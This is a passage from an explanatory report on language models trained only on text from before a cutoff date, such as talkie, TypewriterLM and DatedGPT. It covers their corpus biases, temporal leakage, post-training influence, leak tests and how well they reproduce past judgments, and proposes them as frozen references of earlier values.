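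| Archive | When people answered | What predates ChatGPT's release |
|---|---|---|
| Early US polls | 1936 to 1945 | Everything |
| General Social Survey | Since 1972 | Rounds up to 2021; the 2022 round ran into December |
| World Values Survey | Since 1981, in waves | The first six waves, and most of the seventh, depending on each country's interview dates |
| Moral Machine | From 2016 | The data published in 2018 |
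| Scruples | Before its release in 2020 | Everything |
| Anthropic's chatbot ratings | Before their release in 2022 | Everything |

### From surviving text to past minds

Surveys and verdict collections have identifiable respondents, but a data-cutoff model does not. In *What Do Historical Language Models Model?*, Thierry Poibeau (2026) argues against treating such a model's answers as those of the age it was trained on. According to Poibeau, these models represent the structure of surviving archives, which literacy, genre and preservation have all skewed, and do not simulate past minds or populations. Poibeau proposes a "validity ladder" that separates claims about the texts themselves (textual), about how people of the time talked and argued (discursive), and about what people at large believed (population-level).

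*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, a model trained on English text from before 1931. One statement the model has produced, that a woman "is inferior to a man intellectually", shows how much each step adds.

The textual claim is that surviving English print from before 1931 makes such a sentence likely. A single chatbot reply is weak support even for this, because post-training affects how the model answers. Better evidence would compare the probabilities that the base model gives to the sentence and to its opposite after many different openings. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction in *Chronologic*, a test of how well models represent the past. They argue that a freely written answer shows that a model can produce at least one suitable response, while measured probabilities can show whether the model reflects the patterns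 of a period's writing. Researchers should also find passages in the training text that say what the sentence says.

The discursive claim might be that writers of the 1920s could assert women's inferiority without expecting much objection. Supporting that claim requires knowing who wrote the passages, in what kind of publication, whether they were endorsing the idea or attacking it, and how others responded. The evidence must also come from the right decade. In *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* (2026), the historian Benjamin Breen reports that he asked talkie 100 times what year it was, and the median answer was about 1860. A reply that users take as representative of 1930 may therefore reflect the mid-nineteenth century more.

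Writers of the same period also disagreed. Underwood and colleagues include a question about how much Western education in India owed to the British politician Thomas Macaulay. A British government commission gave Macaulay the credit in 1882, but the Indian nationalist historian Baman Das Basu wrote in 1922 that Indians had introduced it themselves, well before Macaulay's memorandum. A model asked what people thought at the time may give either answer, or a blend that nobody held.

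The population-level claim is that most American adults in 1930 believed women to be less intelligent than men. More text cannot establish this, because the people who wrote were not a representative sample of the people who held opinions. Establishing it would take something like a survey, and no national poll from 1930 exists. The nearest evidence may be a 1937 Gallup poll, in which about a third of respondents said they would vote for a woman for president if she were qualified "in every other respect". The wording suggests that Gallup itself counted being a woman as a shortcoming. But the question was about voting, not intelligence, it was asked seven years later, and Gallup's samples had too few women. The claim may well be true, but the model's sentence is almost no evidence for it.

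### How the filters multiply

An opinion had to pass several filters to reach a model like talkie. First, the person holding it had to be able to write. In the 1870 US census, 20% of people aged 14 and over could not, and the figure was about 80% among Black Americans and other non-white groups. Then a publisher had to print it, which favoured people with money, education or connections. Copies had to survive, and libraries kept bound books more reliably than pamphlets or handbills. Finally, someone had to scan the page and turn it into readable text, which never happens to most handwritten letters and diaries. Text-recognition software does badly with complicated layouts and poor scans, so a cheaply printed newspaper may come out more garbled than a well-made book.

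*Time Machine Experiments* (2026), which tested how talking with a historical model affects people's beliefs about the past, warns that the later stages can compound the earlier biases. The combined effect can be large even if no single stage is especially unfair. Suppose two groups are equally large, and at each of four stages the first group's opinions get through at half the rate of the second's. The first group then supplies (1/2)⁴, or 1/16, as much of the final text as the second, so half the population supplies about 6% of the record.

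Language is another filter. Broadstreet's *History LLMs*, a post on a blog about historical political economy, relays the argument that the unequal survival and digitisation of texts, along with the dominance of some languages, can lead models to reproduce colonial hierarchies. Copyright law also affects which texts are available, regardless of anyone's importance. Books published before 1931 are free to use in the United States, so the supply of training text peaks just before that year and then drops.

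Weights like those used for the old polls would not fix this, because they require knowing each writer's group and having enough writers from every group, and no weight can make up for people who left no text. Underwood and colleagues tried to broaden their material by hand. They began with a random draw from Harvard's scanned books, rejected famous authors, and searched for missing perspectives, adding books by women, the autobiography of a formerly enslaved man, and English-language books printed in cities such as Bombay, Dublin and Tokyo. The resulting 187 texts are more varied, but the researchers say they are not a representative sample and still disproportionately reflect elite experience.

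### The dispute over talkie's corpus

In July 2026 two doctoral students in history and one in computer science criticised talkie's makers for taking whatever text was easiest to get. Polay, Farr and Jack (2026) argue in *The Archive is Not a Toy* that the published English record is probably dominated by white, male, elite writers, and that talkie therefore "speaks confidently for the past in the voice of its narrowest slice". They also object that presenting the chatbot as a language model "from 1930" invites casual users to think everyone then shared its bigotry. Chloë Farr had met two of talkie's makers five months before its release and asked what the corpus would include and how they would acknowledge its gaps. Farr recalls that they showed only vague interest.

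The makers do not seem to have replied publicly, but earlier statements address some of the same issues. In April, Levine and colleagues listed their sources as books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law. They used only English texts because checking the data requires close familiarity with the documents and they are native English speakers. They called adding other languages a high priority, partly to widen the range of perspectives. They also warned that talkie reflects the values of its texts and can offend. According to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Data Trained This AI Model*, they left offensive material in because removing it would distort the historical record. The magazine also quotes Greg Leppert, who directs the Harvard project that supplied much of the text, praising the team's efforts to make the data reflect history rather than their AI tools. His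 praise does not address the critics' complaint, since a corpus free of modern text can still come from a narrow group of writers.

Outsiders cannot measure how narrow talkie's training corpus is, because its makers have not released it. The critics infer their description of it from how such archives usually look. Breen's tests fit that inference. Of 70 descriptions talkie gave of itself, the overwhelming majority were of men, often living in London, with occupations such as physician, journalist or "gentleman". But Breen points out that the etiquette and letter-writing manuals used in post-training strongly influenced the chatbot's manner, so some of these self-descriptions may reflect the manuals rather than the corpus.

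The critics are right about the label and the secrecy if talkie is to serve as a frozen reference. Outsiders can't easily interpret a record of values if they can't see whose values went into it, and the data falls far short of supporting the label "from 1930". In *Introducing talkie*, published at launch, Willison (2026) hoped that the makers would release the text, since it is out of copyright. The critics' complaint about missing guardrails is less persuasive here. Training the model to avoid bigoted answers might suit a public chatbot, but it would make the past look more like the present and so hide some of the change that a reference should reveal. The makers built talkie largely to study how models predict and generalise. A representative sample of 1930s opinion is less important for that work, but problems arise when people treat talkie as one.

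### Heavy posters and English on the web

Some of the old filters were much weaker for web text from roughly 2010 to 2022. Publishing cost almost nothing, and far more women, poor people and members of minorities could publish their views than could in 1930.

But some people wrote far more than others. In a 2019 study of American adults on Twitter, the Pew Research Center found that the most active 10% produced 80% of the tweets. The average person in that group wrote about 36 times as much as the average person outside it: (0.80 / 0.10) / (0.20 / 0.90). A model trained on all the tweets would learn mostly from this 10%, as would a researcher who picked tweets at random. If an archive keeps account names, researchers can reduce the problem by taking the same number of posts from each account. They still cannot recover the opinions of people who only read, or of the large majority of Americans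 who were not on Twitter.

English is overrepresented too. It accounts for a little under half of the pages in Common Crawl, though only about one person in five speaks it. Much of what people wrote, in any language, went into private messages and closed groups that crawlers cannot reach.

Developers then filter the web again when they prepare training data, often with a program that keeps "high-quality" pages. In 2022, Gururangan and colleagues tested a version of GPT-3's filter on American high-school newspapers and found that it favoured papers from larger schools in wealthier, more educated and more urban areas. Moderators had also removed many abusive posts before crawlers copied the pages, so the archives probably understate how hostile people were.

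Web archives from these years have a great advantage over older print because good surveys exist from the same period. If a data-cutoff model for 2021 gives answers far from that year's survey results, researchers can see the gap and perhaps correct for it. But a correction that works for questions about divorce may not work for questions that surveys didn't cover then, such as whether a chatbot should keep a user's secret.

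### What people professed and what they did

Nearly all of these records show what people said was right, which may differ from how they behaved. In the early 1930s the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a Chinese couple, and only one of the 251 hotels and restaurants they visited refused them. When LaPiere later wrote to the same places to ask whether they would accept Chinese guests, over 90% of those that replied said no. The comparison is imperfect, because whoever answered the letters may not have been the person at the desk, and a white professor was usually with the couple. But a historian with only the letters would have concluded that these places turned most Chinese travellers away. In other matters, such as honesty about taxes, people probably profess stricter standards than they keep.

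Some sources are closer to what people did. Breen suggests building simulations of ordinary people from court testimony, account books and lists of the property people left when they died. Court testimony has its own biases, since witnesses had reasons to slant their accounts and courts mostly recorded conduct that someone had complained about.

This gap matters less for checking overseers than for writing history. An overseer's rating, like an archived verdict, is a stated judgment made with little personally at stake. The two are therefore comparable, though neither shows whether the person would have lived by the judgment.

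## How is a model built that knows nothing after its cutoff?

Building a data-cutoff model means training it from scratch, which takes a lot of dated text and computing time. Researchers have also tried telling an existing chatbot to answer as if it were 2019, and giving one some extra training on old text. Both methods take much less text and computing, but traces of the present remained each time.

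### Telling a current model to forget

In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4o and two other models that their knowledge ended at an earlier date, then gave them questions from a set of 1,667. When a question asked directly about a later fact, such as who was president, the models gave the older answer about 82.5% of the time. They dropped newer meanings of words about 70% of the time, for instance by defining "TikTok" as the sound of a clock. But when a later event affected the answer without being asked about directly, they gave the answer that fit the earlier date only 19.2% of the time. For example, a model with a cutoff of 2018 should expect Tokyo to hold its Olympics in 2020, because nobody in 2018 knew that a pandemic would delay them to 2021.

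Models that reason at length before answering did better on this last kind of question. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded about 71% of the time and OpenAI's o3 about half the time. Better instructions also help. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o's share of correct answers rose from 50.5% to 66.4% when it first restated its cutoff and then recalled something relevant from before that date. The failure rate also depends heavily on which questions are used. The same plain instruction changed 57% of GPT-4o's answers in this study but only 14% in the earlier one, perhaps because Asai and colleagues kept only questions that the models could answer correctly without a cutoff. Asai and colleagues also asked Llama 3.3 whether named historical events had ever happened, with the cutoff set at or before the year of the event, so the right answer was always no. Even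 with the best prompt, Llama 3.3 got about one in ten wrong.

Newer models may follow such instructions better, but a model can hold back only what it can identify as later knowledge. That is much easier for the date of an Olympics than for a moral view. Suppose someone asks a current model whether, as of 1930, a doctor may lie to a dying patient. The model would have to work out which parts of its usual answer came from later decades, and its training text does not label them. The makers of Ranke-4B, a family of historical models, point out on Broadstreet that historians have the same problem, since nobody studying the Munich Agreement of 1938 can forget the war that followed.

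The style of a model's prose can also show that it was trained on recent text. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) gave GPT-4o passages from books published between 1905 and 1914, told it the year, and asked it to continue in the same style. A program trained to date prose then estimated when each continuation was written. Its estimates for the real books peaked in the early twentieth century, while those for GPT-4o's continuations peaked in the twenty-first. Showing GPT-4o twenty examples instead of one did not help. They also tested GPT-1914, a small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914. Its prose made less sense than GPT-4o's, but the dating program placed it in the right period.

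Fine-tuning, or training a finished model a little further on chosen examples, came closer. After about 2,000 examples, the smaller GPT-4o-mini also fooled the dating program. For a harder test, the team picked 250 passages on subjects that people now understand differently, such as beriberi, a vitamin deficiency then often blamed on a fungus. Experts had to pick the answer from a real book out of four answers to the same question. They chose the real one 56% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 30%. If they had been unable to tell the two apart, they would have chosen them about equally often.

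In an earlier round, the experts had to judge whether individual answers were plausible for 1914, and they found this difficult even with doctorates and time to look things up. Underwood and colleagues give an example: "How ethnocentric is ethnocentric enough to be plausible for 1914?" Anyone checking whether a model has the values of its period will face the same difficulty.

Fine-tuning on the 250 passages cost $29.50, while training GPT-1914 from scratch would have cost about $1,440 at commercial rates. But in *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery*, Fittschen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that small models trained from scratch on modest historical collections used less computing than fine-tuned ones and kept periods apart better.

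### Removing later material from the text

talkie, the 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931, shows how builders go about this at a larger scale. Levine and colleagues describe two ways for later material to get into such a collection. A catalogue may give the wrong date for a modern document, or an old text may come in a modern edition with a new introduction and footnotes. To catch both, the team built a classifier that examines short runs of words in each document and flags wording that does not fit the period. A phrase like "since the Second World War", for example, cannot come from 1925.

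The filter missed some documents containing text from after the cutoff. When asked who was president in 1936 and what he signed, talkie gave Franklin Roosevelt and three New Deal laws. A well-informed person in 1930 might have guessed Roosevelt, who was already governor of New York, but could not have named the laws. talkie dated two of the laws to 1935, but they were passed in 1933, so its training text probably contained fragments about them rather than a full account. Some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany also got into the model. The share of the text affected by this temporal leakage is unknown but probably small.

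*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters trained on English text from 1700 to 1913, almost 98% of it from Harvard's scanned books. The team deleted library stamps, catalogue numbers and web addresses because an earlier model trained on London texts had produced the words "Digitized by Google". TypewriterLM still had information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. The team traced both leaks to serials, which libraries often catalogue under the year the series began. A 1964 issue of a journal founded in 1900 would therefore pass a filter for text from before 1914. talkie's collection also includes periodicals, so the same fault may explain some of its leaks.

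Most published historical models are trained on English. Exceptions include *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes models trained on Polish from before 1918, and Liu's *Lüshi-1840* (2026). Liu set out to train a model on classical Chinese from before 1840, but the open collections of such text give no publication dates, only a title and at best a dynasty. In the first attempt, a program dated many books by the first dynasty name in their opening lines, so it mistook the surname of Liang Qichao, a writer who died in 1929, for the sixth-century Liang dynasty. Most of the text in the resulting collection was from 1644 or earlier, but twentieth-century material was scattered through it. When Liu gave the trained model a list of imperial reign names up to the one current in 1840, it began to add the name of the next reign, which started in 1851.

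For the second attempt, Liu had a Claude model sort 9,643 books by their titles, categories, lengths and opening characters. Claude supplied only labels, so none of its writing entered the collection. Rules then removed paragraphs that mentioned later reigns, publishers or modern scholars. Searching for the same names again could only confirm that the rules had run, so Liu also checked for signs of later writing that the rules did not use. Liu found at least four books that seem to date from after 1840, and a medical classic that still contained 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor.

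The four books make up 0.05% of the collection. In talkie's 260 billion tokens, the same share would be 130 million tokens, or roughly a thousand books. A single page written after the cutoff can ruin a forecasting test if it contains the answer. A thousand such books among two million would probably change a model's general moral outlook very little, because that outlook comes from all of its text. But they could matter a great deal on subjects that the period's writers barely discussed. If someone asks a model with a 2021 cutoff whether a chatbot may impersonate a dead relative, a few later pages might supply most of the material for its answer.

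### From scanned pages to a trained model

All the pages in talkie's collection were originally printed on paper, and text-recognition software often garbles old print. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on the software's raw output for pre-1931 texts reached only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts, with the same amount of computing. Cleaning the output with simple search-and-replace rules raised this to about 70%. Newer recognition software is more accurate, but it uses language models that sometimes insert modern facts into the transcriptions. According to *Time Machine Experiments*, talkie's makers kept to conventional software for this reason. They are also developing their own recognition system for old print.

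The training itself works as for any language model, but the supply of old text limits its size. A common rule of thumb puts the cost at six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, which for talkie gives

6 × (13 × 10⁹) × (260 × 10⁹) ≈ 2 × 10²² operations.

Another common guideline is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, and talkie matches that ratio. Luo and colleagues had only 54 billion tokens for their 7.24 billion parameters, so they trained on the whole collection about 2.6 times. Liu's model needed almost five passes through its data, even though it has under a billion parameters. Levine and colleagues think they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical English, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. A much more capable model with a 1930 cutoff would need better training methods or many more texts in other languages.

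In April 2026 Levine and colleagues said they were training a model at the level of GPT-3 and hoped to release it that summer. In mid-September their page still listed it for "this summer", and there was no sign of a release by early December.

Even a model's vocabulary, the list of word pieces it uses as tokens, can come from the wrong period. Developers make this list before training, and a list based on modern text includes pieces for modern words. Luo and colleagues avoided this by making their list from the historical collection.

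Some builders train several models so that users can compare them. Levine and colleagues gave talkie a "modern twin" with the same design but trained it on recent web pages. If the two answer a moral question differently, the design is not the reason, but the kind of text might be, since talkie learned from books and newspapers and its twin from websites. This is less of a problem with Ranke-4B, a family of models with four billion parameters, 80 billion tokens of training text and five cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. A judgment that changes from one cutoff to the next may reflect what people wrote in between, although the mix of surviving sources also changes from year to year.

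### Teaching a model to answer without teaching it the present

A base model only continues text, so talkie's makers had to teach it to hold a conversation. Ordinary training examples would have given it the manner of a modern chatbot. Levine and colleagues therefore began with questions and answers taken from old books with a regular structure, including cookbooks, encyclopedias and letter-writing guides. The examples they show date from 1859 to 1914, which may be one reason talkie can seem older than 1930.

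The next stage involved a modern AI system. A program generated prompts, talkie answered them, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the answers. A method called direct preference optimisation then adjusted talkie to make the better answers more likely. For each pair of answers, it minimises

−log σ( β [ log (π(*a*) / π₀(*a*)) − log (π(*b*) / π₀(*b*)) ] ),

where *a* is the answer the judge preferred and *b* the one it rejected. π is the probability that the current model gives to an answer, and π₀ is the probability from a fixed copy of the model made before this stage. β sets how strongly the method holds the model to that copy, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Claude does not write any of the answers at this stage, but its choice of *a* and *b* determines the direction of every adjustment. Its average rating of how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5.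 In a final stage, the makers trained talkie on selected conversations between it and Claude Opus 4.6.

Levine and colleagues acknowledge that this makes talkie less true to its period. After the process, an earlier version answered in the numbered lists typical of web articles. That habit is easy to notice, but a new tendency toward cautious or balanced moral answers would be much harder to detect. The effect on talkie's values may be small, because its answers were rated on how well they followed instructions, not on their moral views. The makers hope to eventually use their own historical models as judges.

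For TypewriterLM, Luo and colleagues used a program that accepted a training answer only if each of its words came from a particular historical passage or from a short list of grammatical words such as "the" and "this". They made 1,000 examples this way and checked them by hand. They also trained the model to write questions for other historical answers, which produced another 287,860 examples. This process also let in some modern influence, because Claude wrote the questions for the first 1,000 examples and modern models helped choose which examples to keep.

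The limit keeps out modern words, but it doesn't guarantee that an answer expresses the views of its source. For example, a passage arguing that women should not vote contains every word needed to argue that they should. People could catch such a reversal among 1,000 examples, but nobody read all of the larger set.

For a frozen reference, it is safer to skip post-training where possible and compare the base model's probabilities for different statements. This is less convenient than a conversation, but no modern judge has shaped the probabilities.

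### Testing whether the cutoff holds

Outsiders who cannot inspect a model's training text can still test the model. One method measures how surprising it finds descriptions of dated events:

surprise = −log₂ *p*(description) / (length of the description in bytes),

where *p* is the probability the model gives to the wording. Surprise should rise for events after the cutoff. Luo and colleagues collected 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 and found such a rise in TypewriterLM and other historical models. A modern model stayed roughly level across the whole period.

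Liu used a similar test but divided each result by that of a modern model, because some passages are harder to predict than others. The ratio averaged 0.958 for events up to 1820 and 1.326 for events after 1840, an increase of 38%. The rise was gradual and began before 1840. The model's main source for the period was a series of court chronicles, and the volumes for the reign that began in 1821 were not compiled until 1856. Liu concludes that the boundary is closer to 1820 than to the date in the model's name.

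Other data-cutoff models probably lean toward the past in the same way, because people keep writing about a year long after it ends. A model with a cutoff at the end of 2021 has the first reports of that year's events but few of the later reflections on them. If a researcher uses it to represent the judgment of 2021, the gap between the model and today's overseers is larger than the dates suggest, and more of any difference between them may come from background change.

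A gradual rise in surprise also cannot rule out small leaks, and none of Liu's tests of the model detected the later material already found in its training text. Luo and colleagues therefore asked several models directly about 1,744 of their events. talkie showed some real knowledge of about nine of the 1,025 events after its cutoff, or 0.9%. The version of TypewriterLM trained on the larger set of examples did so for 0.6%. These rates are low partly because the models are weak. TypewriterLM showed knowledge of only about a fifth of the events from before its cutoff. One smaller model showed no leaks, but it also showed almost no knowledge of earlier events.

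All these tests check for facts. Luo and colleagues warn that social values from after 1913 may also have leaked into their model, and that these would be hard to detect because someone would have to prompt the model for particular answers and judge them. Leaked values are a more serious problem than leaked facts for a frozen reference. The best protection is to date the texts carefully before training, since testing the finished model may not reveal the leak.

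### Models with cutoffs from 2019 to 2022

Checking AI's influence requires a much later cutoff than talkie's. Most models deliberately built with cutoffs this late come from finance, where researchers test whether a model can predict share prices from news. The test is invalid if the training text includes what happened next.

*Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) introduced ChronoGPT, a series with a version for every year from 1999 to 2024. The same team's *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) added versions that follow instructions. The team says that the instruction tuning also used only text from before each cutoff. An earlier series, TiMaGPT, has twelve small models with cutoffs from 2011 to 2022, trained on news and old versions of Wikipedia articles. Two more recent series are larger or better documented,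 and they differ in ways that matter for measuring drift.

Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, trained a four-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens of web text in chronological order, saving a copy when the text reached the end of each year from 2013 to 2024. The 2021 copy has had less training than the 2024 copy, as well as older text, so either could explain a difference in their moral judgments. Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DatedGPT*, trained a separate model for each of the same twelve years, each with 1.3 billion parameters and trained on about 100 billion tokens. These models are smaller, but their equal training makes comparisons between years much fairer.

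Both series use web pages sorted by date. Yan and colleagues rely on crawl dates, which should keep out later text. But their pages come from FineWeb-Edu, a collection whose makers kept pages that a classifier rated as educational. They had trained that classifier on ratings by Llama 3, a model from 2024, so even the version with a 2013 cutoff reflects, to a small extent, a 2024 model's ratings.

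Post-training again introduces more modern influence. Kelly and colleagues used existing sets of instructions and answers, many of them written by recent AI models, and removed examples that mentioned events after the cutoff. This filters out later facts, but the remaining answers still have the style and perhaps the attitudes of modern chatbots, which a pre-AI reference should exclude. Yan and colleagues had a recent DeepSeek model turn web pages from each year into questions and answers, and limited the wording in nearly the same way as Luo and colleagues. Unlike talkie's makers, builders of a 2021 model could train it on human ratings of chatbot answers from before ChatGPT, such as the comparisons Anthropic released in 2022, instead of using a modern AI judge.

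### Older models that happen to predate ChatGPT

Some ordinary models also have useful cutoffs because their developers trained them early enough or used older text. The first version of Meta's Llama, from February 2023, has the least certain cutoff in the table. Meta lists web crawls from 2017 to 2020 and copies of Wikipedia from the summer of 2022, but does not date every source.

| Model and developer | Newest training text | Largest size | Can people still run it? |
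|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | End of 2017 | 1.5 billion parameters | Yes, on a laptop |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 2019 | 175 billion | No |
| Pythia (EleutherAI) | 2020 | 12 billion | Yes |
| OPT (Meta) | September 2021 | 66 billion as a public download; 175 billion on request | Yes |
| BLOOM (BigScience) | Early 2022 at the latest | 176 billion | Yes, with about 350 gigabytes of memory |
| Llama, first version (Meta) | Probably 2022 | 65 billion | Yes |

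OPT comes closest to the end-of-2021 cutoff, and BLOOM is the most useful for languages other than English because its developers trained it on 46 human languages. Pythia's training text is the best documented of the group because it comes from a published collection called the Pile. Researchers can search the Pile for passages behind an answer, though copyright complaints have made parts of it harder to get.

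All of them are very weak by 2026 standards. When Yan and colleagues ran GPT-2 and small versions of OPT and Pythia on a broad academic test with four choices per question, the models scored between 23% and 25%, which is what guessing would give. The newer series with deliberate cutoffs did no better. The first Llama is stronger, and its smallest version beat the four-billion-parameter model of Kelly and colleagues on all seven of the tests they report. But the first Llama, OPT, Pythia and BLOOM can take in only about 1,500 words at a time, and GPT-2 half that, so an overseer could give these models a short moral dilemma but not a long record of what an AI agent did.

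Their size is only part of the problem, because developers have since learned to train much better models on the same amount of text. A large laboratory could train a strong model on web text from before 2022. Kelly and colleagues think most of the gap between their models and unrestricted ones comes from scale, and they used only a trillion tokens from a collection of 15 trillion. A larger model with a careful cutoff would probably be a far better reference than any in the table, but the best-known series so far come from university groups with limited computing power.

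### Why a frozen model needs open weights

The original GPT-3 would have been a natural reference point for 2019. But OpenAI never released its weights (the numbers that training produces), so people could use it only through the company's servers. In January 2024 OpenAI switched it off and offered replacements trained on newer text. After that, anyone who had questioned GPT-3 in 2021 could keep the answers but couldn't ask it anything new.

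A company can also change a model without renaming it, or add hidden instructions or filters. These changes are harder to notice than a shutdown, and users may mistake their effects for a difference between past and present judgment. Many services also don't show the probabilities that a model gives to different wordings, which researchers need in order to use a base model well.

Anyone can keep a copy of an open-weights model and run it on their own machines. Levine and colleagues published talkie's base model as a 53-gigabyte file under a licence that lets others copy and share it. With a published hash of the file, users in 2036 could check that their copy is still the 2026 model. It is worth publishing the hash soon after release, because developers can replace files even on public sites. In late May 2026, talkie's page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, listed all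 three models as updated earlier that month. The updates may have changed only the descriptions, but a user who hadn't recorded a hash could not be sure.

Public models can also disappear, or be released without usable weights. In July 2026, Kelly and colleagues could not find the weights of DatedGPT, although Yan and colleagues give an address for them. Liu could not test another classical Chinese model because its public folder contained no usable weights. Several institutions should therefore keep copies of the models, as with text archives.

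The same weights can give different answers if the software, the rounding of numbers or the setting for how randomly the model picks words changes. A complete frozen reference would therefore include the program that runs the model, the list of tokens, the exact wording of each question and a set of recorded answers to compare against. It should also include the training text, which talkie's makers have not released. Without it, a user can show that the model has not changed since 2026 but cannot check how much of the training text really comes from before 1931.

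## How well do these models reproduce the judgments of their time?

Some psychologists hope to use data-cutoff models as stand-ins for people who died before anyone could survey them. *Large Language Models based on historical text could offer informative tools* (Varnum, Baumard and colleagues, 2024) proposes training models on the writing of past societies and giving them the questionnaires and experiments used on living volunteers. If this worked, a model with a 2021 cutoff could answer on behalf of the overseers of 2021.

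Researchers who study past attitudes usually rely on indirect signs such as divorce records, crime figures and the wording of old books, Michael Varnum explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Ghosts of Ancient Civilizations Help Us Connect with Bygone Cultures?* Evidence that current models can imitate living people made a more direct method seem possible. Varnum mentions a study of 70 survey experiments, probably *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues. They had GPT-4 predict 476 effects, such as how far a message shifts opinion, from experiments with 105,165 Americans. Its predictions correlated with the real effects at 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect match, and were at least as accurate as human forecasters' predictions.

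But an effect is a difference between two groups, so a model can predict it correctly even if its estimates of both groups' opinions are off by the same amount. To serve as a frozen reference, a model must estimate the opinions themselves accurately.

The most direct test would use a survey from the model's cutoff year whose results are not in its training text. Researchers would ask the model the same questions and check whether it reproduced the share of people holding each view, both overall and in each group. The model would also have to do better than simpler methods, such as extending a trend line or asking a current model to guess. Nobody can run this test on talkie, because national polls began only in the mid-1930s. The available evidence comes from how well talkie matches the writing of its period, how its judgments compare with slightly later polls, and how models with recent cutoffs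 compare with modern surveys.

### Recognising period writing and producing it

Chronologic, the test that Underwood and colleagues released in September 2026, has 866 questions based on 187 texts published between 1831 and 1930. About two-fifths of the questions ask for a missing sentence or phrase, and just under a third ask for a new passage or a line of dialogue. The rest test knowledge and reasoning, including whether a model can recognize that a question had no answer yet. One of these asks for the main advantage of the ferrite rod antenna from the viewpoint of a 1924 handbook for radio hobbyists. The right answer is "insufficient information", because nobody built one until the 1940s.

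Every question describes a setting, such as a theosophical magazine published in New York in 1903, and has at least one authentic answer from a text of the time. It also has several wrong answers from other books, other periods or modern language models.

The test can score models in two ways. In likelihood scoring, as in the tests for leaks, a program measures the probability the model assigns to each possible answer, averaged over the answer's tokens so that long answers are not penalized for their length. The most probable answer counts as the model's choice. In free generation, the model writes its own answer, and a judge compares it with the authentic and wrong ones. The table gives results for the two groups of questions that involve the most writing.

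| Model | Missing text: authentic answer ranked first | New passages: authentic answer ranked first | New passages: score for the model's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, base model | 39.5% | 24.9% | 12.6 |
| talkie, after post-training | 37.4% | 23.8% | 32.9 |
| talkie's modern twin | 18.2% | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 8.6% | 9.5% | 13.2 |
| The same Qwen model, trained further on old books | 36.2% | 14.9% | Not reported |
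| GPT-4o | Not reported | Not reported | 26.0 |
| GPT-5.6 | Not reported | Not reported | 71.7 |

talkie's base model leads in likelihood scoring, both here and on the knowledge questions. Its modern twin does much worse despite having the same design, so the old text must account for most of the difference. Still, talkie ranks the authentic answer first for only a quarter of the new passages. Underwood and colleagues conclude that no model they tested is yet a firm foundation for research that relies on these probabilities.

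Much of talkie's lead on missing text may come from style. The Qwen model went from 8.6% to 36.2%, nearly level with talkie, after further training on 119 old books. That many books are probably enough to learn the style of the period but not the views of a century of writers. On new passages, where the writer's social position matters more, the Qwen model gained only about five points and stayed well behind talkie.

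The team's error analysis includes a result more relevant to a frozen reference. Some of the wrong answer choices were negations of the authentic one. For example, a 1910 book on Argentina claims that French trade will flourish wherever there are "women and luxury", and the negated version says it will wither wherever there are "scarcity and simplicity". In likelihood scoring, models preferred the negation only 17% of the time. Clumsy wording in the negations may partly explain this, but a negation is a better test of content than a passage from another century because it keeps much of the original phrasing.

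The results also support using the base model where possible. Post-training cut talkie's likelihood accuracy on knowledge questions from 44.0% to 25.1%.

For free generation, Claude Sonnet 5 judged the new passages. It repeatedly compared two answers to the same question and picked the one that better fitted the setting. The team then gave each answer a strength θ, chosen so that

P(answer *i* beats answer *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^(θⱼ − θᵢ)),

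which is roughly how chess ratings work. A further formula turned the gap between a model's answer and the authentic ones into a score out of 100. The team set that formula so that authentic answers would average 90, because otherwise they would have averaged somewhere between 33 and 65. The order of the models is therefore more informative than their distance from 90.

The scores also exaggerate how different the answers look to people. Six human readers compared pairs of answers, and each 10-point gap between two models' scores made readers about 5 percentage points more likely to prefer the higher-scoring model's answer. At that rate, a reader would choose GPT-5.6's answer over talkie's about 69% of the time. The readers agreed on only two-thirds of the pairs, so people also find the answers difficult to judge.

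One question shows how hindsight can spoil an answer. GPT-4o had to say how a US Army engineer writing in 1861 would have replied to the suggestion that rifled guns were bound to replace smooth-bore ones. It wrote that both would coexist "until rifled technology matures further", and scored 16 out of 100. The judge gave no reasons, but its instructions warned against answers that were too sure rifled guns would win.

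### Which score matters for a frozen reference?

GPT-5.6 imitates writing from the past using information about later events, and revises its answer until it sounds right. It can score well by producing one suitable answer. A frozen reference has to show how acceptable a judgment was compared with its opposite, so the probabilities a model assigns to the two judgments matter more. These probabilities do not measure what share of the population agreed, because they describe only surviving text, the lowest rung of Poibeau's ladder.

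Underwood and colleagues found that even the best current models tend to exaggerate the features of old prose that differ most from present norms, adding "thees and thous" where they do not belong and making female characters too pious. A model with this bias would overstate value drift if used as a reference point.

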